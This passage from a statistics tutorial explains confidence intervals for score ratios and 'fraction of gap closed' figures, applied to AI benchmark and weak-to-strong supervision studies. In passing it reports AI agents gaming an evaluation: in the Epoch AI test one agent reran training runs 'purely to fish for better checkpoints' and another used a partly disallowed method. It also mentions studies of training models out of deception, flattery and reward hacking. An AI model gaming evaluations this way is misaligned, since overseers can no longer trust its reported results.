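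The interval has no upper limit because the test cannot reject very large ratios. As the candidate ratio grows, $T(r)$ approaches −2/1.2 = −1.67 and never reaches −1.96. To rule out a ratio of a million, we would have to rule out a baseline score of almost exactly zero, and we can't do that when the measured score is only 1.67 standard errors above zero.

The negative ratios belong to the same wedge of lines as the positive ones. In the geometric version of the method, each line's slope is a ratio, and the wedge runs from 63° above the horizontal axis, past the vertical at 90°, to 92°. The ratio grows to infinity as the line approaches the vertical, then jumps to large negative values just beyond it.

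True scores cannot be negative, so we can drop the negative ratios without lowering the coverage. We can then claim only that the new model scores at least about twice as much as the baseline, with no upper limit. That is weaker than "five times the score", but it still excludes equality. The test of the difference also rejects equality, since $T(1)$ is 3.4.

A Fieller set can also cover the whole line, which means that the data reject no ratio at all. von Luxburg and Franz give the exact condition:

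$$\frac{\bar{y}^2V_x - 2\bar{x}\bar{y}C + \bar{x}^2V_y}{V_xV_y - C^2} \le t^2.$$

For independent scores, the left side is the sum of two squares, one for each score's distance from zero in standard errors.

| Shape | Condition | Position of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | $g$ is below 1 | does not reach the vertical axis |
| Everything outside an interval | $g$ is above 1, but the whole-line condition fails | crosses the vertical axis without containing the origin |
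| Whole line | the whole-line condition holds | contains the origin |

Suppose a baseline scores 1% with a standard error of 1 point, and a new model scores 1.5% with a standard error of 1.2. The sum of squares is 1² + 1.25² = 2.56, which is below 3.84. The largest value of $T(r)$ over all ratios is the square root of 2.56, or 1.60, so the test can't rule out any ratio at this confidence level, despite the measured gain of 50%. The difference, 0.5 points with a margin of 3.1, is still worth reporting.

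Even when the whole-line condition fails, the set may exclude only negative ratios, which are impossible. For example, if two independent scores are each 1.5 standard errors above zero, the sum of squares is 4.5, so the set excludes only negative ratios. If neither of two independent scores differs significantly from zero, the data exclude no possible ratio.

### Inverting the ratio

In the example where the baseline scores 2% and the new model scores 10%, dividing the baseline's score by the new model's gives a finite interval. The new model's score is five standard errors above zero, so $g$ is only 0.15. The measured ratio is 20%, with an interval from −3.6% to 51%, so the baseline scores at most 51% of what the new model scores.

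The inverted statement gives the same finding, since 1/1.97 = 0.51. A baseline score of zero makes the original ratio infinite but the inverse ratio zero, so very large ratios become inverse ratios close to zero. Both statements have the same confidence level, but the inverted one is easier to print in a table with a column for each limit.

Other comparisons also have finite intervals. The new model leads by 8 points, with an interval from 3.4 to 12.6. Its error rate is 90% instead of 98%, a relative reduction of 8.2%, with an interval from 3.5% to 12.7%. Inverting the ratio does not help if both scores are near zero, as in the whole-line example.

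### Counts near zero

Fieller's method assumes normally distributed scores, which is unrealistic when a model answers only one or two questions correctly. If a model gets one of 100 questions right, the usual 95% interval for its accuracy runs from −1.0% to 3.0%. If it gets none right, the estimated standard error is zero. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that an ordinary bootstrap or t-interval then shrinks to zero alone and misses any true rate above it.

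The Clopper–Pearson method uses the exact binomial distribution and includes every true rate that could plausibly have produced the observed count. With no correct answers out of $n$, its upper limit is $1 - 0.025^{1/n}$, or 3.6% for 100 questions. With one correct answer out of 100, the interval is 0.03% to 5.4%.

Another option is the Wilson interval, which recalculates the standard error for each candidate rate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compares it with the usual interval for a model that finds 88% of 30 relevant texts. For the 12% that the model misses, the usual interval is 0.4% to 23.7% and the Wilson interval is 4.5% to 28.1%. If this 12% were the denominator, it would barely pass the check with the usual interval but pass easily with the Wilson interval.

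*Frequentist Analogues of Priors and Posteriors* (Schweder and Hjort, 2002; online 2026) gives one exact method for the ratio itself. When correct answers are rare, their counts approximately follow a Poisson distribution. If two models take separate tests of equal size and the new model's true accuracy is $r$ times the old model's, each correct answer in the combined total comes from the new model with probability $r/(1+r)$. A binomial interval for that probability therefore converts into an interval for $r$.

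Suppose the baseline gets 2 of 100 questions right and the new model gets 10 of another 100. Ten of the twelve correct answers come from the new model. The Clopper–Pearson interval for that share is 51.6% to 97.9%, which gives an interval of 1.07 to 47 for the ratio of the new model's accuracy to the baseline's. Fieller's method, with standard errors of 1.4 and 3.0 points, gives a lower limit of 1.45 and no upper limit.

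The exact method gives an upper limit because two correct answers are strong evidence against a true rate near zero. A baseline with a true rate of 0.1% would get two or more right on only 0.5% of such tests. Fieller's method doesn't account for this because it uses the standard error at the observed 2% for every candidate. If the baseline had got no questions right, the exact method would also have given no upper limit, only a lower limit of 2.2 on the ratio.

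This calculation covers one trained model of each kind, so it leaves out seed variation. It also treats the two counts as independent, which usually makes the interval too wide when both models answer the same questions.

### Why no reliable method always gives a finite interval

Unbounded sets come from the problem of estimating a ratio, not from a flaw in Fieller's method. Gleser and Hwang (1987), in *The Nonexistence of 100(1 − α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter*, proved that in some models no method can combine a positive confidence level with a finite expected length. Koschat (1987), in *A Characterization of the Fieller Solution*, proved that for the ratio of two normally distributed estimates, no procedure that always gives bounded intervals reaches the stated confidence level. He also showed that in a large class of sensible procedures, only Fieller's has exactly the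 right coverage.

Moss (2019), in *Infinite Diameter Confidence Sets in Hedges' Publication Bias Model*, states the Gleser–Hwang theorem in a general form with three conditions:

1. Some sequence of possible distributions of the data converges to a limiting distribution.
2. Any data that can occur in the limit can also occur under every distribution that the researchers consider possible.
3. The quantity of interest grows without bound along the sequence.

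Every confidence method then has some chance of giving an unbounded set, whatever the true value is.

Benchmark scores satisfy these conditions if the baseline's true score can be arbitrarily close to zero. If the new model's true score stays at 10% while the baseline's falls from 1% to 0.1%, 0.01% and so on, the ratio rises from 10 to 100, 1,000 and beyond. Meanwhile, the data look more and more like those from a baseline with a true score of zero.

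The proof starts with a true ratio of 1,000. A 95% method must include 1,000 in at least 95% of experiments, so its set must reach that far at least that often. The same holds for every larger ratio. All these cases produce nearly the same data as the limiting case, so in the limiting case the set must be unbounded in at least 95% of experiments. By the second condition, the data that lead to an unbounded set can also occur when the baseline's true score is higher. The probability of such data is negligible for a baseline 27 standard errors above zero, as in the running example.

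A method whose intervals are always finite can have arbitrarily poor coverage. Suppose one model's true score is 10% and the baseline's is zero, and such a method gives an upper limit below 1,000 in 99% of experiments. If the baseline's true score were 0.005% instead, the true ratio would be 2,000, but the data would look almost the same. The interval would therefore contain the true ratio in little more than 1% of experiments.

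More data help for any particular baseline but do not remove the worst case. The same problem arises in models where an explanatory variable is measured with noise. For these models, Hwang and Liu (1992) note in *Existence and nonexistence theorems of finite diameter sequential confidence regions* that confidence sets of finite diameter have a minimum coverage of zero at every fixed sample size, even if their coverage approaches the right level as the sample grows. Dufour (1994) found the same failure in related economic models and showed that the bootstrap cannot fix it.

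The theorem no longer applies if researchers know a positive lower bound for the denominator. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch, 2019) shows that with such a bound, and limits on the size of the noise, useful finite intervals exist for a given sample size, but only up to a certain confidence level.

### The objection to a 95% set that contains everything

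A set that covers the whole line is certain to contain the true ratio, so giving it 95% confidence seems absurd. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld used such trivial intervals to argue that the Neyman-Pearson theory is inadequate for drawing conclusions from data. *In Defense of the Neyman-Pearson Theory of Confidence Intervals* (Mayo, 1981) replies that this criticism rests on a misinterpretation of confidence levels.

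The 95% refers to all experiments together. A set that covers the whole line always contains the true ratio, so the other sets must contain it less than 95% of the time. Franz gives an example in which 10% of the sets are unbounded. If all of these cover the whole line, the other 90% of sets contain the true ratio 94.4% of the time.

The gap can be much larger. If both true scores are tiny compared with their standard errors, about 85% of the sets cover the whole line, and the other 15% contain the true ratio only 66% of the time. The objection therefore matters in practice, because a reader who sees a set that excludes some ratios may trust it too much.

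Franz describes Tsao and Hwang's suggestion to state 100% confidence when the set excludes nothing and 95% otherwise. This is correct for the sets that exclude nothing, but it raises the average stated confidence above 95%, while the sets still contain the true ratio in only 95% of experiments.

Schweder and Hjort call the whole-line set an "embarrassing conceptual problem" but agree with Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory of confidence intervals, that it is not disturbing. Their example is an index of monetary conditions in Norway. The interest rate's weight in this index, which economists assume cannot be negative, is a ratio of two regression coefficients. The published 95% interval for the weight ran from zero to infinity.

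Schweder and Hjort work out how much confidence the data can support by calculating the confidence that the ratio lies below each possible value. For Norway, this rises from 2.5% at zero to 96.2% at infinity, so no informative statement can have more than 93.7% confidence. Schweder and Hjort recommend leaving out the uninformative 95% interval and making the less ambitious statements that the data allow. The same calculation gives a maximum of 74% for the whole-line example of 1% and 1.5%.

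For the hard benchmark with scores of 2% and 10%, the 90% interval is 2.2 to 382 and the 80% interval is 2.6 to 22. Readers can learn more from both intervals and the 95% set together than from any one alone. Researchers should either choose the levels before seeing the data or show several. If they search for the highest level that gives a finite interval, they are selecting results based on how the denominator turned out.

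### Reporting a ratio only if its denominator passes a check

Some researchers leave out any ratio whose denominator is too uncertain. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) reports a ratio only if the confidence interval for its denominator excludes zero, and would otherwise state that the reference is unusable.

The rule prevents a common exaggeration. If an intervention lowers the rate of misbehaviour from 1% to 0.5%, the "50% reduction" may be pure noise, and the percentage alone doesn't show this. Nadaf's intervention blocks certain directions in the model's internal activity throughout the harmful training. The main denominator is the misbehaviour rate of models trained without the block, and it is precise enough to avoid this problem. Those models misbehaved in 27.7% of answers, with an interval from 21.3% to 34.6%, so $g$ is about 0.06.

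The numerator is a bigger problem because models trained with the block misbehaved in none of their answers. The bootstrap interval for the reduction therefore runs from 100% to 100%, which Nadaf acknowledges is degenerate. The answers came from 83 groups of prompts, and with none affected, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit is 4.3% of groups. If we treat the 27.7% in the denominator as exact, the data support a reduction of at least about 84%.

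Reporting a ratio only when its denominator passes a check also changes how often the reported intervals contain the true ratio. Franz warns that this coverage can be arbitrarily low, because a researcher who reports only bounded intervals is in effect using a method that never gives unbounded ones. The next table shows the effect for a new model with a true score of 10% and the same standard errors as before, 2 points for the new model and 1.2 for the baseline. It assumes that the noise is normally distributed and that the researcher reports the Fieller interval only if the baseline's score is significantly above zero.

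| Baseline's true score | True ratio | Experiments that report a ratio | Reported intervals that contain the true ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 83 | 3% | 20% |
| 0.6% | 17 | 7% | 65% |
| 1.2% | 8.3 | 17% | 85% |
| 2.4% | 4.2 | 52% | 95% |
| 3.6% | 2.8 | 85% | 97% |

The baseline must score at least 2.35% to pass the check. A baseline with a true score of 0.6% passes only if luck raises its measured score to about four times the true value, and the measured ratio is then about a quarter of the true ratio. The rule does little harm if most baselines are well above the threshold. It does the most harm in a collection of hard benchmarks, where the few ratios that pass are the ones whose baselines scored too high by chance.

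These errors nearly all go in one direction. When a reported interval in the upper rows of the table misses the true ratio, the ratio lies above the interval. It is therefore still safe to claim that the new model is at least twice as good, but not that it is at most ten times as good. For reductions the consequences are reversed, because a baseline rate of misbehaviour that is too high by luck makes an intervention look more effective than it is.

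*Measured or Real?* uses a check of this kind when correcting correlations for noise, which involves dividing by an estimate of how reliable the measurements are. It applies the correction only if the reliabilities differ significantly from zero, and then divides by their upper confidence limits rather than the estimates. A reliability estimate that is too high by chance therefore makes the correction too small, which is the safer error. In simulations with low reliability and at most 50 units, the method made no correction in 84–94% of runs. With 500 units, it made no correction in only 12% of runs, and the correction more than halved the mean squared error.

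It is better to give no ratio than to give one without an interval. According to *Fieller Intervals* by Statsig, a company that analyses online experiments, the company's software shows only the observed relative change when $g$ is 1 or more, which happens in under 5% of the comparisons on its platform. For the hard benchmark, readers would see a gain of 400% with no sign that the true figure could be 100% or 10,000%.

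Researchers can avoid the selection by publishing the Fieller set whatever its shape. *Gas-surface scattering and collisional feedback in rarefied hypersonic flow* (2026), a physics paper, does this when it checks its simpler intervals for ratios of heating and energy. It solves Fieller's inequality without requiring a bounded solution and keeps denominators that are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

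### Cutting the set to a possible range

Removing negative score ratios was harmless because no true ratio can be negative. Cutting an interval at any limit that follows from a quantity's definition is harmless for the same reason. *KBF* (2026), a method for detecting whether a company secretly serves a different language model from the one it advertises, estimates a share as the ratio of two averages. It cuts the interval for that share to between 0 and 1.

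Cutting an interval this way cannot lower its coverage, but it can make the result look more precise than it is. For example, an interval for a share that runs from 0.97 to 1.60 is cut to 0.97 to 1. The cut interval is narrow mostly because of the boundary, and the original interval is a sign that the estimate may be biased. If the whole interval lies above 1, nothing remains. *KBF* keeps such empty results instead of replacing them with the nearest possible value, so readers can see that something went wrong. For a ratio of two scores, cutting at zero never leaves an empty set, because the measured ratio is always in the Fieller set and is never negative.

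An upper limit on a score ratio requires outside knowledge of how low the baseline's true score can be. The 100% maximum score is not enough by itself, because the baseline's true score could still be arbitrarily close to zero. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a baseline that does no worse than guessing has a true score of at least 25%, so the ratio cannot exceed 4. If the interval is cut off at 4, its upper end comes from this assumption rather than from the data.

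If researchers instead cut every confidence set at 100 only because larger ratios look implausible, their intervals are always finite, but coverage is zero whenever the true ratio is above 100. A Bayesian analysis applies such judgements more gradually, through a prior distribution that makes extreme values unlikely. Moss recommends this for the publication-bias model, where researchers can agree that average effects are rarely large. For a baseline that scores near zero, the upper limit of the Bayesian interval depends heavily on how much probability the prior gives to scores even closer to zero, so researchers should repeat the calculation with a different prior.

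## Putting an interval on the fraction of a gap closed

A score ratio becomes unstable only when the baseline scores close to zero. A claim such as "97% of the gap closed" can become unstable even when every model scores well, because its denominator is a difference between two scores. If the baseline scores $b$, the new method $m$ and a stronger reference model, the ceiling, $c$, the fraction of the gap closed is

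$$\frac{m-b}{c-b}.$$

The fraction of a gap closed is the gain divided by the gap. Researchers who train strong models on labels from weaker ones call this fraction the performance gap recovered, or PGR.

Unlike a score ratio, the fraction makes sense even on scales without a true zero, such as Elo ratings. Adding the same number to all three scores changes neither the gain nor the gap, and rescaling the scores multiplies both by the same factor. On a multiple-choice test, the points that models earn by blind guessing therefore cancel out.

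The gap is a less precise denominator than the baseline score. A baseline score of 50% with a standard error of 1 point is 50 standard errors above zero. If the ceiling scores 54% with the same standard error, the gap is 4 points with a standard error of 1.4, which puts it less than three standard errors above zero.

### How the shared baseline enters the calculation

Fieller's method works as before, with the gap in place of the baseline's score and the gain in place of the new method's score. Write $V$ for the variance of each mean score and $C$ for the covariance of two of them. The three inputs are then

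$$V_{\text{gain}} = V_m + V_b - 2C_{mb},$$

$$V_{\text{gap}} = V_c + V_b - 2C_{cb},$$

$$C_{\text{gain,gap}} = V_b + C_{mc} - C_{mb} - C_{cb}.$$

The covariance contains $V_b$ because the same baseline score appears in both differences. If the baseline comes out a point too low by chance, the gain and the gap are both a point too large.

Suppose the baseline scores 50%, the method 53% and the ceiling 54%, each with an independent standard error of 1 point. The gain is 3 points and the gap is 4, so the method closes 75% of the gap. In squared points, both variances are 2 and the covariance is 1. With a critical value of 1.96, whose square is 3.84, the calculation is:

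1. The coefficient of $r^2$ is 4² − 3.84 × 2 = 8.32.
2. The middle term is 3 × 4 − 3.84 × 1 = 8.16.
3. The last term is 3² − 3.84 × 2 = 1.32.
4. The square root of 8.16² − 8.32 × 1.32 is 7.46.
5. The limits are (8.16 − 7.46)/8.32 = 0.08 and (8.16 + 7.46)/8.32 = 1.88.

Fieller's 95% interval runs from 8% to 188%. The delta method, which treats the ratio as a straight-line function of the gain and the gap, gives 12.5% to 137.5%. Its lower limit is close to Fieller's, but its upper limit is about 50 percentage points lower. Fieller's interval is finite only when $g$ is below 1. Here $g$ is 0.48, compared with 0.006 for the score ratio in the running example.

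Leaving out the covariance would widen the Fieller interval to between 6% and 283%. If all three models answer the same questions and each pair of mean scores has a correlation of 0.5, both variances and the covariance are halved, and the interval narrows to between 32% and 134%. If a lucky set of questions raises all three scores by the same number of points, the effect cancels completely in the fraction of the gap closed, but only partly in a ratio of scores.

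Cutting these intervals off at 100% would be wrong because the ceiling is another model's measured score, which a good method may beat.

### When the gap is too small

Now suppose the method scores 52% and the ceiling 52.5%, with the same standard errors. The fraction rises to 80%. The three terms in Fieller's inequality become −1.43, 1.16 and −3.68, which makes the quantity under the square root negative. The parabola opens downwards and never reaches zero, so the Fieller set is the whole line. The data are compatible with the method closing all of the gap, closing none of it, or widening it.

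If the baseline and ceiling scores have independent standard errors of 1 point each, the measured gap must exceed 2.8 points for the interval to be finite. Smaller gaps are common. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) calls PGR invalid when the weak model scores higher than the strong ceiling. The formula still gives a number in that case, but it is misleading. If the baseline scores 50%, the ceiling 46% and the method 48%, PGR is 50% even though the method scores 2 points below the baseline.

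Discarding negative gaps removes only the most obvious failures. If the true gap is 1 point and its standard error is 1.4, the measured gap is negative in 24% of experiments. Researchers would report a fraction in the other 76%, even when the gap they divide by is very small.

The research group EleutherAI ran into this problem when scores were close to the maximum. It trained Llama 3 8B on labels from a much smaller model and used AUROC to measure PGR on 25 datasets. On four of them, the weak model, the student and the ceiling all scored above 0.999, so the gap was less than 0.001. EleutherAI left these four out of its later results. One of its charts also cuts off some extremely low PGR values.

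A few extreme fractions can dominate an average. Suppose a method gains 10 points on a dataset with a gap of 20 and loses 2 points on another with a gap of 1. The fractions are 50% and −200%, which average −75%, although the method gained 8 points in total out of a possible 21, or 38%. Dividing the total gain by the total gap gives a larger denominator, and Fieller's method applies directly to this ratio. The ratio gives more weight to datasets with large gaps, so it measures something slightly different. The median fraction weights every dataset equally and isn't affected by how extreme the outliers are.

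Some researchers use raw scores instead of PGR. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) calculated PGR for several weak models, found that its variation between them gave no meaningful insight, and switched to test accuracy.

### Testing a threshold without dividing

Many claims about a gap need no ratio. To test whether a method closes at least half the gap, we can subtract half the gap from the gain and check whether the result is above zero. For a general fraction $f$, the quantity is

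$$(m-b) - f(c-b) = m - (1-f)\,b - f\,c.$$

At one half, this is the method's score minus the midpoint between the baseline and the ceiling. In the first example the midpoint is 52%, so the method is 1 point above it. When the three scores have independent errors, the variance is

$$V_m + (1-f)^2V_b + f^2V_c,$$

or 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5. The standard error is 1.22 points, so the method is only 0.8 standard errors above the midpoint. The estimate of 75% is weak evidence that the method closes even half the gap.

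| Claim | Gain minus that share of the gap (points) | Standard error (points) | Standard errors above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| closes more than 0% | 3 | 1.41 | 2.1 |
| closes more than 25% | 2 | 1.27 | 1.6 |
| closes more than 50% | 1 | 1.22 | 0.8 |
| closes more than 100% | −1 | 1.41 | −0.7 |

A one-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.64 standard errors, so the data support only the first claim. The highest threshold they support is 22%.

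This is Fieller's test for a single candidate ratio, so it cannot conflict with the Fieller set. It also gives a result in points, with an interval that is always finite. In the example with the 2.5-point gap, the Fieller set excludes no ratio, but the method is 0.75 points above the midpoint, with an interval from −1.7 to 3.2. The method is therefore unlikely to fall short of halfway by more than about 2 points.

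The test assumes that the ceiling is truly better than the baseline. If the ceiling is 4 points worse, a method that loses 1 point is still 1 point above the midpoint. Researchers can guard against this by also requiring the method's gain over the baseline to be significantly above zero.

Health economists changed their statistics for the same reason. They summarize a new treatment by dividing its extra cost by the extra health it brings, measured in quality-adjusted years of life. The extra health is a difference between two groups of patients, and its confidence interval often includes zero. Treatments with opposite effects can also have the same ratio. A treatment that costs £1,000 more and adds 0.05 years has a ratio of £20,000 per year, and so does one that saves £1,000 and takes away 0.05 years.

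In the late 1990s, they began to use net benefit, which is the extra years of health multiplied by what a health system will pay for each one, minus the extra cost. Suppose a treatment costs £2,000 more, with a standard error of £600, and adds 0.10 years, with an independent standard error of 0.06. The ratio is £20,000 per year, but its Fieller interval is unbounded. If the health system pays up to £30,000 per year, the net benefit is £1,000, with an interval from −£2,700 to £4,700. We can't tell from this evidence whether the treatment is worth its price, but the interval gives a range for the possible loss or gain.

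Health economists still publish the ratios, but net benefit is easier to average, test and use in a regression. Its drawback is that someone has to choose the price of a year of health. Many health systems have an official or customary price, but AI research has no agreed fraction of a gap that counts as success. Health economists who don't want to commit to one price plot the result for a range of prices. A table of several thresholds, like the one above, serves the same purpose for the fraction of a gap closed.

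### Performance gap recovered

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced performance gap recovered (PGR) in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) to study how humans might one day supervise models more capable than themselves. A small model stands in for the human. The researchers fine-tune it on correct labels, then use its predictions, errors included, to fine-tune a much stronger model. They also fine-tune a copy of the strong model on correct labels, and its performance is the ceiling. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as the copy trained on correct labels.

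With the simplest training method, the largest models often recovered more than half the gap on 22 language datasets. On data for training ChatGPT's reward model, which predicts which answers people prefer, the share recovered was roughly 10%. For the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, adding a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions raised the median share recovered on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%.

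Burns and colleagues give these figures without intervals. Taking the median limits the effect of an occasional dataset with a tiny gap, but it doesn't show how much the result would change with other datasets. A simple interval for the median uses only the ranking of the fractions. With 22 independent datasets, the range from the 6th to the 17th fraction contains the true median in about 98% of cases. That percentage would be somewhat too high here, since four of the datasets come from the same ethics benchmark.

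One of their charts, which compares ways of deciding when to stop training, does have error bars. They show the standard error across datasets and pairs of models. On the language datasets, stopping at the best point according to the correct labels gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. They don't count this as a valid method, because nobody has the correct labels in the situation they want to imitate. Still, a choice of checkpoint that would seem minor in a table of accuracies can change the PGR by 15 points.

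### From 0.23 to 0.97

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the same problem to AI agents. The researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods by hand and reached a PGR of 0.23 on judging which of two chat answers people prefer. Nine agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it for five days and reached 0.97. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion.

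A chart of the hand-tuned methods has error bars of one standard error, but the 0.97 has no interval. Its precision depends on the size of the gap in points, which the fraction doesn't show. The task has two possible answers and the weak model beats chance, so the gap must be below 50 points. The table assumes that each score has a standard error of 1 point and that the errors are independent.

| Gap (points) | 95% Fieller interval for a fraction of 97% |
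|---|---|
| 5 | 49% to 187% |
| 10 | 72% to 130% |
| 20 | 84% to 112% |
| 40 | 90% to 104% |

We could not tell in any of these cases whether the agents' method fell short of the ceiling or beat it. When the fraction $f$ is this close to 1, noise in the baseline hardly matters, because its weight in the variance formula is $(1-f)^2$. Noise in the ceiling matters almost as much as noise in the method, so a laboratory that trains its ceiling model only once has weak evidence for a figure of 97%.

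The advantage over the human result is much more secure. Both fractions have the same baseline and ceiling, so we can compare the two methods' scores directly, without dividing. The difference is 74% of the gap. Even if the gap were only 5 points, the difference would be 3.7 points, or 2.6 standard errors.

The claim "four times the human result" is harder to defend. Dividing 0.97 by 0.23 cancels the gap and leaves the humans' gain as the denominator. If the gap is 20 points, that gain is 4.6 points, and the ratio of 4.2 has an interval from 2.8 to 9.9. If the gap is 10 points, the gain is 2.3 points, and the interval has no upper limit.

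These intervals cover only chance variation in the three scores. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set effectively became a validation set, and picking the best of many attempts inflates the result. Other datasets give a better check. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method reached 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code, the latter about twice the human result. Their second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. Results differ between tasks by far more than the width of most intervals in the table, so the 0.97 is a poor guide to the method's performance on a new task.

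Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. They report a gain of 0.5 points, which is within the noise, and don't convert it to a fraction of the gap closed.

### A ceiling fixed at perfection

Measuring "safety headroom closed" removes one source of noise by setting the ceiling at a perfect score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026, used this measure when Claude Opus 4.8 agents trained small models to stop behaviours such as deception and flattery. For one benchmark, with scores between 0 and 1, the fraction is

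$$\frac{m-b}{1-b} = 1 - \frac{1-m}{1-b}.$$

This is the relative reduction in errors, so Fieller's method applies directly to the two error rates, as in the running example.

The denominator is now the headroom, the baseline's distance from a perfect score, which is usually much larger than the gap between two models. Chen and colleagues also used only benchmarks on which the baseline scored below 0.9, so the headroom was always more than 10 points. Their benchmarks have about 200 test examples on average. If each example is marked right or wrong, a baseline score of 0.9 has a standard error of 2.1 points with 200 examples, which puts the headroom 4.7 standard errors above zero, far enough for a finite interval. But their rules allowed as few as 25 examples, and with 25 the standard error would be 6 points and the interval would be unbounded.

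For a more typical case, suppose training raises a model's score on 200 test examples from 50% to 80%. The training closes 60% of the headroom, with an interval from 47% to 72% if we treat the two scores as independent and ignore variation between training runs.

The headline figures combine three to five benchmarks. For each of the ten behaviours, Chen and colleagues report one percentage, without an interval, for the best of 44 to 221 methods. The percentages range from 26% for flattery to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored, with deception at 82%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the highest of several noisy results biases such figures upwards.

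Each percentage is the geometric mean of the fractions for the individual benchmarks, which is the nth root of the product of n fractions. Chen and colleagues chose it so that a method must improve every benchmark, since one fraction of zero makes the result zero. This also makes the result sensitive to noise on the benchmark with the least progress. Suppose a method closes 60% of the headroom on two benchmarks and 5% on a third, where the baseline got 100 of 200 examples right. That 5% is five more correct answers than the baseline, and the geometric mean is 26%. If the gain were ten answers instead of five, the geometric mean would be 33%. It would be 15% with a gain of one and zero with no gain. The ordinary average would stay between 40% and 43% in all these cases.

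A fixed ceiling is known exactly, but it may be unreachable. If some test examples have wrong labels and no method can legitimately score above 90%, the rise from 50% to 80% closes 75% of the achievable gap instead of 60%. The interval of 47% to 72% doesn't include this uncertainty because it was calculated with the ceiling fixed at 100%.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which reached 65% on an automated safety audit. The released version, after Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%. The early version ends 7 points behind wherever it started, but the fraction of the gap it closed depends heavily on its starting score. That fraction would be 83% if it started at 30%, but only 42% if it started at 60%.

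### Fractions of a human method's gain

The ceiling can also be another method's result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which AI agents tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The human method lets a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain over a strong baseline, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to the full report (Owen, 2026).

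Owen and Bye state the 15% without an interval. If the human method gained 10 points and each score had an independent standard error of 1 point, the interval would be −15% to 39% for Sol and −31% to 27% for Fable. We could not say that Sol did better than Fable, or that either improved on the baseline. But both intervals lie below 50%, so noise of this size would not change the main conclusion that neither agent came close to the human method. When the fraction is near zero, the human method's score contributes almost nothing to the variance, so more runs of the baseline and the agent's method would narrow the interval most.

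Noise had already affected the agents' own reports. Both agents reran nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by luck more likely. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Epoch AI excluded the improvements from these reruns from the results.

The choice of definition changed Sol's figure more than that. On a generous assessment, its method achieved 35% of the human gain. But the method made training much slower, and part of it was not allowed by the task. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and counted only the allowed part, the figure fell to 15%. Both percentages describe the same work, so an interval around either one would not show how much the result depends on the definition.

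## When a simpler method gives the same answer, and when it fails

Researchers often use simpler methods than Fieller's to put an interval on a relative gain. In the running example, a baseline scores 40% and a new method 46%, and Fieller's interval for the 15% relative gain runs from 6.9% to 24.0%. Most simpler methods give endpoints within a percentage point or two of these because the baseline's score is estimated precisely.

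### Formulas that avoid the quadratic

The delta method treats the ratio as a straight-line function of the two scores near their measured values. Write $\hat r = \bar y/\bar x$ for the measured score ratio. With the same variances, covariance and critical value as in Fieller's method, the interval is

$$\hat r \pm \frac{t}{\bar x}\sqrt{V_y - 2\hat r C + \hat r^2 V_x}.$$

In the running example, the square root is 0.0159, which gives the ratio a standard error of 0.0398. Multiplying by the critical value of 2.14 gives a margin of 8.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from 6.5% to 23.5%. Unlike Fieller's interval, it is symmetric around the estimate.

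Another option is to compute the interval for the logarithm of the ratio and then convert the limits back. The standard error of the log ratio is 0.0346, which is the delta method's standard error divided by $\hat r$. Multiplying it by 2.14 gives 0.074. Dividing and multiplying 1.15 by $e^{0.074}$ gives the limits, a gain of 6.8% to 23.8%. This interval never includes negative ratios, but it requires both scores to be above zero. *MOVER confidence intervals for a difference or ratio effect parameter* (2021) describes a related log interval as usually similar to Fieller's.

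The crudest shortcut treats the baseline's score as exact and divides the new method's interval by it. Franz calls this the zero-variance method and found it in several psychology studies. Its standard error is $\sqrt{V_y}/\bar x$, and in the running example it gives an interval of 7.4% to 22.6%. This is close to Fieller's interval only because ignoring the baseline's noise narrows the interval about as much as ignoring the fact that both were scored on the same test widens it.

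For a claim about these exact 1,000 questions, the covariance is zero, so nothing offsets the first mistake. The standard error is 2.2 points instead of 3.4, which in large samples would reduce the coverage of a 95% interval to about 80%. The method is correct if the baseline has no noise, for example if it is a finished model that always gives the same answers and the claim concerns only these questions.

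### Methods that start from individual results

The index method pairs each run of the new method with a run of the baseline, divides the new method's score by the baseline's, and computes an ordinary confidence interval for the average of these ratios. In the running example, five pairs would typically give a gain of 15.3%, with an interval from about 6% to 25%. This interval accounts only for variation between runs, so it too applies only to these test questions.

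The index method is biased because it divides by single runs, which are noisier than their average. More runs don't remove this bias. In the running example it is only 0.3 percentage points, which is harmless with five pairs, but with 500 the interval would be so narrow around the wrong value that its coverage would fall to about 87%. If the two methods' runs share nothing, the pairing is also arbitrary, and a different pairing gives a different result.

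The percentile bootstrap makes no use of a standard error formula:

1. Redraw the data at random, with repeats allowed, keeping together results that belong together.
2. Recompute both mean scores and divide them.
3. Repeat thousands of times and sort the ratios.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the limits.

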